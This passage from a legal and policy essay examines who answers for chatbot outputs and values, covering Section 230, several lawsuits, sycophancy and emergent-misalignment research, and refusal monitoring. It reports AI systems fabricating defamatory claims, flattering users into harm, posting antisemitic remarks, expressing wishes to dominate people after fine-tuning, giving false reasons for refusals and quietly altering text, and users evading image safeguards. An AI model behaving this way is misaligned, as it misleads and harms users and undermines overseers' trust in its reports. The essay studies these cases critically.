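The First Amendment strongly protects the columnist and the newspaper, but either can lose a defamation suit, a claim over a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The platform normally can't lose one over a user's post. The typewriter's maker is liable if the machine gives its owner an electric shock, but not for what she types on it.

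A chatbot's developer partly fits several analogies. Its model composes new sentences, as a columnist does, but nobody at the company has thought of those sentences or agreed with them. Like an editor, the developer decides what kinds of answers it wants, but it does so before any answer exists. Like a platform, it waits for users to begin. When a user only wants the spelling in a petition corrected, the developer is more like a typewriter maker. One conversation can include all of these roles, so a court that puts chatbots in a single category will misjudge some of their answers.

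### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website can therefore be a host for some of its text and a content provider for the rest. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing site had no protection for questions about sex, sexual orientation and children that it required its users to answer. The site was still protected for what users wrote in an open comment box.

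When a voter asks a chatbot about income tax, the voter provides the question and the model composes the reply. None of the people whose text the model draws on provided the sentences in that reply, though a developer could argue that the model only recombines their text at the user's request. Under Section 230, partial responsibility for the reply is enough to make the developer a content provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that a program that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Neither view binds a court, and the question remains unsettled.

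Section 230 fits better when the harmful words came from someone else, as when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or tidies up a libel that the user typed. Products that let users design a chatbot fall in between. On Character.AI, users can create a fictional character to talk to by entering a name, a description and a definition. Section 230 might protect the company for a defamatory description that a user wrote, but the character's replies come mainly from the company's own model.

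Some courts have narrowed Section 230's protection even for platforms. Omegle paired strangers for conversations, and in 2022 a federal court allowed a suit over its pairing of minors with adults because the alleged defect was in the matching, which happened before the users said anything. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court cited *Moody* and held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. On that reasoning, a company that claims an editor's rights over some material gives up a host's immunity for it.

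### Four accounts of who speaks

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), published by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, is one of the fullest arguments that a developer speaks through its model. It starts from the protection for compilations that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody*. Barthold argues that a developer's training choices shape the opinions in its model's outputs, so the outputs are the developer's expression even if nobody foresaw a particular sentence. Barthold rejects Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that a human may have to make the expressive choice. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. On this view, it is enough that "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain".

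Barthold's best evidence is the 2024 scandal over Gemini's images. The public blamed Google for them, and Google changed the system, which makes sense only if people saw Google's decisions in the pictures. This is persuasive evidence that a developer speaks through a pattern across many outputs, but weaker evidence that it speaks through a single sentence. Pollock could look at a canvas before he sold it, and the books in a library have human authors, whereas a developer sees almost none of its model's answers and may disagree with many of them.

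A second group of scholars puts more weight on the people who use the model. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson accept that a program has no rights and that its creators may have some. But they think users' rights to receive what the model writes and to use it to speak for themselves are probably more important. Barthold also calls the reader's right the stronger argument.

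The precedents for a right to receive speech do not depend on the speaker having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The senders were foreign governments, which could hardly claim First Amendment rights, but the addressees could. Christian Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, adds the case of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners sued a Georgia city over the licence it required for his performances. The court observed that a cat is not a person protected by the Bill of Rights, but this leaves open whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had a right to do so.

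Dobson Santiago also warns that a company could use this argument to attack almost any consumer protection rule, since every product that emits words has listeners whose rights the company could invoke. He would therefore have the First Amendment protect ideas and information but not a system's functional design, such as a lack of age checks. He admits that this line is fragile. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate messages, the design consists largely of those messages.

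Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything. He reasons that the model has no rights and that the user asked the question but did not write the answer. The developer built a system that can say almost anything, including much that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse, so its outputs are no more the developer's expression than a child's remarks are her parents'. Salib wants to leave room for safety laws, such as limits on help with biological weapons, that courts might otherwise strike down. But developers can retrain a model to answer a question differently by next month, which parents usually can't do with a child.

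Plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the chatbot is a faulty product which a company designed and sold and whose harm it could foresee, so the ordinary law on unsafe goods applies. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the mother in *Garcia*, described the central question as whether the model was a defective product. According to Tech Policy Press' *From dolls to downloads*, courts increasingly let such claims proceed against social media platforms, ride-hailing apps and chatbots. This account can coexist with the others, because a court can treat the binding of a book as a product and its contents as speech. Barthold objects that a chatbot's whole function is to talk, so very little of it corresponds to the binding.

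### An opinion, an error and a poem

Three examples show the differences. In the first, a developer announces that income tax should be abolished and trains its model to argue for that. In the second, a model falsely tells a user that the leader of a tax campaign stole from the campaign, though nobody at the company intended the model to say this. In the third, a user supplies the subject, the metre and most of the lines of a poem against the tax and asks the model for the remaining rhymes.

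| Account | Trained-in opinion | Unintended falsehood | Dictated poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expression | Fits well, much like a newspaper editorial | Makes the developer the speaker of something it never believed | Fits poorly |
| Rights of listeners and users | Protects readers who want the opinion | Protects readers' access to information, though the falsehood itself is worth little to them | Fits well, because the user is the speaker |
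| Not protected speech | Fits poorly, because the developer intended a message | Fits well, because nobody meant to say it | Fits only the rhymes that the model added |
| Behaviour of a product | Fits poorly, because the complaint is about an idea | Asks whether better design would have prevented it | Fits the software but not the poem |

An opinion that a developer trains into its model is a problem for Salib's argument, which depends on developers not designing their models to convey a particular message. The developer doesn't write the model's sentences, but a political party speaks through the canvassers it briefs without writing what they say. A law forbidding the model to argue for abolition would be an ordinary attempt to suppress an opinion.

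The accounts diverge most over the false accusation. If it is the developer's speech, the campaign leader can sue the developer for defamation, subject to the constitutional limits on such suits. If it is nobody's protected speech, those limits would not apply, and a state could make developers pay for every falsehood, however careful they had been. Treating it as a product failure usefully shifts the question to what the developer could have done, such as adding a search for sources or a filter for accusations against named people, although courts have rarely applied product law to reputational harm.

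Nearly everyone can agree that the poem is the user's speech. The user chose the message and most of the words, and a ban on the poem would restrict the user's speech whatever the status of the model. The US Copyright Office drew a similar line in January 2025, when it said that prompts alone do not make someone the author of what a model generates, but that people keep copyright in their own writing where it remains visible in the output. The developer's values matter here mainly when the model refuses to help or softens the poem without being asked.

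### What *Garcia* decided

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The company moved to dismiss, and AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to throw out suits blaming media for a suicide or a killing, whatever the legal theory.

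On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). In deciding such motions, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Judge Conway ruled that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, just as an earlier case had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects as speech. She replied that the question was how the two were alike, and that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" were speech. She thought the output looked closer to Justice Barrett's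 example of a language model left to decide for itself what counts as hateful.

She also allowed the product claims, but only where they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms of its characters, which stammered and often insisted that they were real people. She also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices, and claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had helped its maker. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

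Judge Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, that the app was defective or that it caused the death. She also did not consider what editorial rights a developer might have, because the defendants had based their argument on their users' rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suspects that the companies relied on users' right to receive the messages so that they could avoid saying who had published them, since they might want to deny being the publisher in a defamation case. He thinks this weakened their defence and confused the court. He is also uncomfortable celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to what he heard, and he thinks the distinction between the app and the ideas in it is illusory.

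Goldman has a point about the human mannerisms, because a stammer is a design decision but reaches the user as words. Age checks and reporting buttons are easier to separate from the conversation. Goldman still objects that a court couldn't constitutionally require age checks, but he wrote before the Supreme Court upheld them for some sexual material in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, explains that a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court can't automatically appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged immediate review, arguing that the judge had overlooked the expressive nature of AI output and read too much into Barrett's concurrence. The case settled in January 2026, along with several similar suits. No appeals court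 reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### What *Walters* decided

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false accusation made by ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it invented an account in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the story and established within about 90 minutes that it was false.

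Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, counts three independent grounds, any of which would have been enough:

- The answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly.
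- OpenAI was not at fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he could not.
- Walters had suffered no actual damage, as he admitted, and he hadn't asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages.

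Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the ruling at length, including Judge Cason's answer that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. She treated OpenAI much like a publisher, asking what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would do. But she didn't need to decide whether the words were OpenAI's speech, or what would happen if the reader had believed the accusation and a private citizen had lost a job over it.

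Both sides had reason to dislike the role of warnings. Before the ruling, in a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then repeats the slander. Goldman, who thought the suit hopeless, agrees that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, none will be left to bring. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard against which a court would judge its care. AEI (2025), a conservative think tank, defends the result because it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors. AEI adds that a newspaper that printed the false accusation would be easier to sue, which gives journalists a reason to check.

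*Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), an earlier brief from a New York University law clinic, took neither side. It insisted on proof of fault and pointed to product liability law as a way to assess a developer's design decisions. For a plaintiff, that would be more practical than showing what somebody at OpenAI believed about Mark Walters, since probably nobody there had thought about him.

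Defamation claims can influence a model's values even if no court rules on them. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI.

### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused, Ikner, then a student there, pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida for wrongful death, gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn, among other claims. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), the family alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, that it helped him plan the attack, and that it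 "accepted Ikner's framing, elaborated on it" and asked questions that kept him talking. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged harm.

More suits followed, including one filed in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada have also sued the company.

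OpenAI has added defences as the suits have progressed. Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, reported that the company argued in September that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that it told the court in October that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the widow's answer that the First Amendment could not shield OpenAI's conduct. The plaintiffs amended some of their complaints, and on November 25 Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too. No ruling on liability was known by then.

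The families make two kinds of allegation. The first is that ChatGPT supplied particular facts, though OpenAI can point out that a library or a search engine would have supplied them too. The second is that ChatGPT kept going along with a delusional user over thousands of messages, which no library does. A tendency to accept whatever framing the user offers is one of a model's values. The families still have to prove that ChatGPT showed this tendency in this case and that it made a difference to the attack.

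### An author's rights and an author's responsibility

OpenAI has described ChatGPT differently in different courts. In its brief in *Walters*, OpenAI (2023) argued that there was "no publication" and that a journalist had misused a "software tool". Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* adds that the company suggested its outputs could hardly count as statements of fact because they were probabilistic. In Florida, OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't a product. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and calling ChatGPT a "tool" in a defamation brief doesn't have to mean that it is a "product" in a tort case. But if its answers are neither published statements nor the behaviour of a product, it is hard to see which body of law would hold anyone responsible for them.

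Developers' best reply is that publishers' responsibility is limited too. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that awarding damages in a private lawsuit is an exercise of state power, and it protected honest mistakes about public officials. The leading case on harm from bad information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe. A federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that a book's paper and print can be a defective product but its ideas can't. The court also worried that liability would deter people from writing about nature.

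FIRE applies *Winter* to chatbots and argues that the risk of self-censorship is greater for them. Unlike a newspaper, a developer can't check every sentence before publishing it. A developer worried about lawsuits would therefore use blunt methods and might block whole subjects, starting with practical questions about health, chemicals or repairs. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. It also accepts that systems that act as companions or take actions in the world may raise different issues from those that answer questions.

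*Winter* supports developers less than this suggests. Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia. It had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them, so the court held only that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of such a book. A developer is more involved in what its model writes than Putnam was in the encyclopedia. The court also distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots rely on them much as they would on a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. A chatbot that explains how to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones resembles the encyclopedia, but one that identifies a mushroom from the user's photograph is closer to the chart.

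Publishers can also lose in court when they intend the harm. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed a suit over a manual for contract killers after the publisher conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help murderers. Plaintiffs will seldom find such intent in an AI company, so negligence claims are more likely.

A developer can consistently claim both an author's rights and an author's limited liability, but it can't as easily claim those rights and then deny having published anything. If a company called a model's views on taxation its own protected expression, it could still argue in a defamation case that it had taken reasonable care over a false sentence the model produced. But it would lose the argument that it had nothing to do with the sentence, and probably Section 230 protection as well.

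### Who answers for a model's values

Lawsuits concern particular answers because those are what cause the harm. A model's values show only across many answers, and the developer's authorship is clearer there. Nobody at the company writes a reply about income tax, but the company decides how to train the model and when to release it, and it can correct a tendency that turns out to be wrong, as Google did with Gemini's images.

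How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it knew and could have found out. Suppose tests with paired prompts show that a model regularly writes better letters against a tax rise than for it. Training can have unintended effects, so the developer may truthfully say that it never chose the difference. If it sees the results and releases the next model without trying to fix the problem, that excuse no longer holds. An editor who keeps printing a columnist after learning that she makes up quotations is in a similar position. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't excuse the developer either, because it prepares users to check a date or a name but doesn't show them which way the model leans.

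Most of this responsibility is not a legal duty, and some of it never could be in the United States. A developer that openly trains its model to oppose income tax would probably be exercising a constitutional right. That right protects the developer from the government but not from criticism, and readers can still expect it to state the position publicly, explain it and reply to critics, as they would expect of a newspaper with an editorial line.

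Several companies often contribute to one AI product. If a business builds a tax adviser on another company's model and writes a system prompt that favours higher taxes, the business is responsible for that lean. If the lean was already in the model, the business may not know about it, and the developer is better placed to find it. The *Garcia* order went further, allowing a claim to proceed that Google had supplied part of a defective product. Goldman warns that if suppliers faced strict liability for whatever others built on their models, they might stop letting anyone build on them. Holding each company responsible only for the tendencies it put into the system, or could reasonably have tested for, would avoid that result. It would also require the developer to tell its business customers what it had tested.

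## Values set in training and posts judged after publication

When a platform finds a false post about a tax, it can remove the post. A developer whose model makes the same false claim has to change the model, or the instructions and software around it, and the change will also affect answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

### From post to appeal, and from data to answer

Suppose a user posts that a proposed income tax rise will take half of everyone's wages, which is false. A large platform typically deals with the post like this:

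1. The post appears, and other people can read it.
2. A user reports it, or a classifier flags it. The classifier is a program that has learned from moderators' past decisions to estimate what a moderator would decide about a new post.
3. A moderator checks the post against the platform's community standards. If the classifier is confident enough, the software decides alone.
4. The platform removes the post, labels it, shows it to fewer people or leaves it up.
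5. The author learns of the decision and may appeal, and the platform can put the post back.

A chatbot's answer about the same tax depends on work that the developer mostly finished months earlier:

1. The developer collects text and decides what to leave out, which affects how often the model meets each view of income tax.
2. Pre-training fits the weights to that text.
3. In post-training, the developer trains the model on example answers written by people or by other models.
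4. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. The developer tests the model, releases it, and adds a system prompt and perhaps an output filter.
6. Somebody asks about the tax, and the model writes an answer.

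The ratings affect far more than the answers raters see. In the standard method, the reward model gives answers A and B scores a and b, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is about 73%. The reward model then scores answers on subjects that no rater looked at. If raters slightly prefer answers that sound confident, the chatbot may come to sound more confident about tax, medicine and history.

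Moderation begins with a post that someone objects to, and a platform can restore a wrongly removed post without touching any others. A developer that regrets a change to its model can go back to the previous version, but it then loses the new version's other improvements. An author who successfully appeals a removal gets the post back, whereas a voter who complains about a slanted answer can at most improve the answers that other people receive.

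### Written principles as training material

When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024, it said it would use the document to guide the researchers and raters who produce training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI also describes the Spec as a target for its models and does not claim that they already meet it.

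Anthropic uses its document more directly in training. In its Constitutional AI method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. The model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace some human ratings. Anthropic says its approach has changed considerably since 2023, but that Claude still uses the constitution to construct training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company also uses the constitution to rank responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it.

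Community standards mostly list what users may not post, so a post can follow every rule and still be dull, rude or one-sided. A behaviour policy also has to describe a good answer, including its tone and when the model should take a side on an issue such as a tax. Some parts of Anthropic's document resemble community standards. Azar mentions hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, alongside the principles that make up most of the document.

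Moderation rules and behaviour policies also take effect differently. A moderator can name the rule that a post broke, and a platform can apply a new rule to old posts the next day. Training on a behaviour policy makes many small changes to a model's weights, so no answer is tied to a particular clause. A chatbot can give a reason for refusing to discuss a tax, but it generates that reason the same way it generates any other text. Amending the policy doesn't change a chatbot's behaviour until the developer retrains the model or puts the new rule in a system prompt.

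*Transcript* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a talk by Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Willner said that moderators read the rules once or twice, form an approximate idea of them and apply that idea until they get into trouble. Classifiers copy those decisions and need thousands of new examples whenever a policy changes, so they often lag behind it. He also said that current ways of steering models share a lot of "DNA" with moderation. Both do depend on people sorting examples by a written rule, but a classifier that has learned a rule badly misjudges other people's posts, while a model that has learned one badly writes worse answers.

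OpenAI and Anthropic have given up copyright in these documents, and OpenAI has released test prompts. This lets outsiders compare a model with its policy and lets rival developers train on the text.

### A flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

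In an account published on May 2, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery.

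The Model Spec already told models not to flatter users, but training moved ChatGPT away from that sound policy. A preference for pleasing answers spread across subjects, although nobody had decided that ChatGPT should approve of people stopping their medication or listed opinions for it to endorse. During those days, the model would probably have been more ready to agree with whatever view of income tax a user's question implied. A platform's moderators could not have corrected that by reviewing answers one at a time.

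### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have deliberately produced a more extreme version of this spread through fine-tuning, in which a developer or customer trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm or dominate people when asked unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, came from eight questions chosen because they drew interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

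Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts from the earlier work. The correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned, but every set of wrong answers did, and the subtly wrong ones had a slightly stronger effect. When a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

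The researchers then looked for a cause inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they associated with toxic characters in the pre-training text, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes this to models learning patterns that resemble different types of people. On this account, training on wrong advice about cars teaches the model to write as a careless or malicious person would, and such a person would also give bad advice about money. Further training on about 200 benign examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

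Other researchers have found the effect less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, each with two random starting points, and tested them on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect both times, and both were among the largest. The effect also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40, before its other answers changed. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples produced an apparent cure almost at once, but much of it came from a difference in answer length.

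The format of the training text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests that the same material can influence a model's attitudes more in the format of post-training, where the model learns to reply to a user, than as plain text.

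None of these experiments was meant to change a model's view of income tax. They mostly used data that was wrong or harmful by design, and the models trained on correct advice stayed normal, so there is no reason to expect that teaching a model to treat a tax evenly would make it malicious. The experiments do show that a developer can't assume a change stays within its subject. If a legislature ordered developers to correct their models' answers on one political issue, testing those answers alone would miss side effects elsewhere, and a single overall score could miss them too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed a good deal in which behaviours had become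 worse.

### Moderation under another name?

One objection is that chatbots are already moderated. Companies block requests, refuse subjects and rewrite instructions when an answer embarrasses them, much as platforms do with posts. ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to the American election campaigns before election day in 2024. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied the policies of 14 American text and image generators and found that they resembled those of online communities. The generators' policies set out what is forbidden, how the companies detect it and what happens to users who break the rules. Unlike community policies, they cover both what the user types and what the tool produces.

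The objection is right about output filters. A filter judges one request or answer at a time, and the company can review and reverse the decision without retraining anything. Ordinary moderation safeguards could therefore apply, including a reason and a way to appeal. Gao and colleagues found that companies' policies described these poorly. The contrast between judging before and after publication also isn't absolute, because platforms scan some uploads before anyone sees them and a filter can stop an answer halfway through.

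System prompts are a less clear case. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in public replies on X. xAI deleted posts, as a platform would, but it also removed the instructions it held responsible. It later said that an update separate from the underlying model had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including instructions to speak bluntly without fear of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. These instructions did not mention Hitler or Jews. Like the reward signal in GPT-4o, general instructions about manner had changed the substance of answers on many subjects, although xAI could withdraw them far faster than it could have retrained the model. A few days later, Grok changed its answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, reportedly again because of a new system prompt.

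Refusals can come from a filter or from the model's training, and users often can't tell which. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to reproduce the text. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter on its own. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and the filter flagged 2.4%. About four-fifths of the filter's flags were for violence, including one for a biography of Joe Biden that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

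Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter did not become more restrictive. OpenAI had announced no change. The researchers had only about ten pages per topic, so the rise may amount to four pages, and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a page in one round and repeated it in another. To check a similar rise on abortion, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to repeat one newly refused page 100 more times. It refused openly 88 times and avoided the task the other 12, but never refused a control page about skilled workers. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI intended the change. The test is also unlike ordinary use, since people rarely ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia article.

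The models often gave doubtful reasons for refusing. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. Yet the researchers counted more than 380 cases in which it repeated a page longer than one about the persecution of Uyghurs that it had refused as too long. Newer models also refuse less openly. Dai and colleagues found answers that appeared to comply but left out or replaced parts of the text. Such refusals are hard to count or appeal, and hard to distinguish from the ordinary selection that goes into any answer.

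The objection fails for that ordinary selection, which makes up most of a model's values. When a chatbot puts the economic arguments about a tax before the moral ones, or describes one side's case more warmly, it blocks nothing, so there is no decision to review or text to release. A regulator that treated AI values as a moderation problem would see the election questions Copilot refused but miss any lean in the answers it gave.

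### The Grok images

In early 2026, Grok's image tools on X gave governments a reason to act on what a system can do rather than on each output. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and the British regulator Ofcom treated Grok as subject to design duties under the Online Safety Act. Just Security supports this approach by analogy with product liability, competition law and environmental law, which can all address arrangements that predictably cause harm as well as single wrongful acts. Takedown also requires more work as the number of images grows.

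X first responded by blocking some prompts in certain countries, but users could get around the block with software that hides their location. Someone in another country could also make an image of a British woman that reached Britain within minutes. Just Security concludes that X should apply its limits worldwide.

It is less clear what the capability is. An image model that can draw a naked person can illustrate an anatomy book, and nobody can tell from a photograph alone whether the person in it agreed to the picture. Regulators mostly want a system that reliably refuses to undress real people, rather than one without the general skill, and this requires a filter or trained refusals to assess each request. Regulating the capability therefore means holding the company responsible, before any victim complains, for how well that control works. This is a real change from takedown duties, but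 individual outputs still define the harm and show whether the control has failed.

It also works only while the company runs the system. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) points out that people can remove the guardrails from open models and evade those on closed ones. It concludes that platforms should apply the same rules to harmful content regardless of who or what made it. This is compatible with Just Security's argument. A duty on xAI would have prevented many of the Grok images, and platforms still need their ordinary rules for images made with other models.

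Just Security suggests that regulators could extend the same approach to other abilities, such as writing malware, impersonating particular people and generating targeted disinformation at scale. The last of these involves politics. A model uses the same ability to write a persuasive false letter about a tax rise as to write an honest one for or against it, so removing one would remove the other. A rule could still forbid a developer to help with known fraud, such as letters giving a false voting date. But if a model leans to one side on taxation, there is no prohibited image or separate ability to restrict, so a regulator would have to judge opinions. The approach suits outputs that are unlawful whatever their politics.

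### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. It can release a better version and ask users to switch, but they can keep running the old one. Deleted posts can also survive as screenshots, but these only repeat what the post said, while a copied model generates new answers for as long as someone runs it.

Later users can also change the model's values. The research that Domingues and colleagues review found that even small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Retraining can also go against a government's wishes, as it did with Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore makes its last effective decision before release, and a government that wanted to control the model's values would also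 have to act by then.

### Is control of training a ban before publication?

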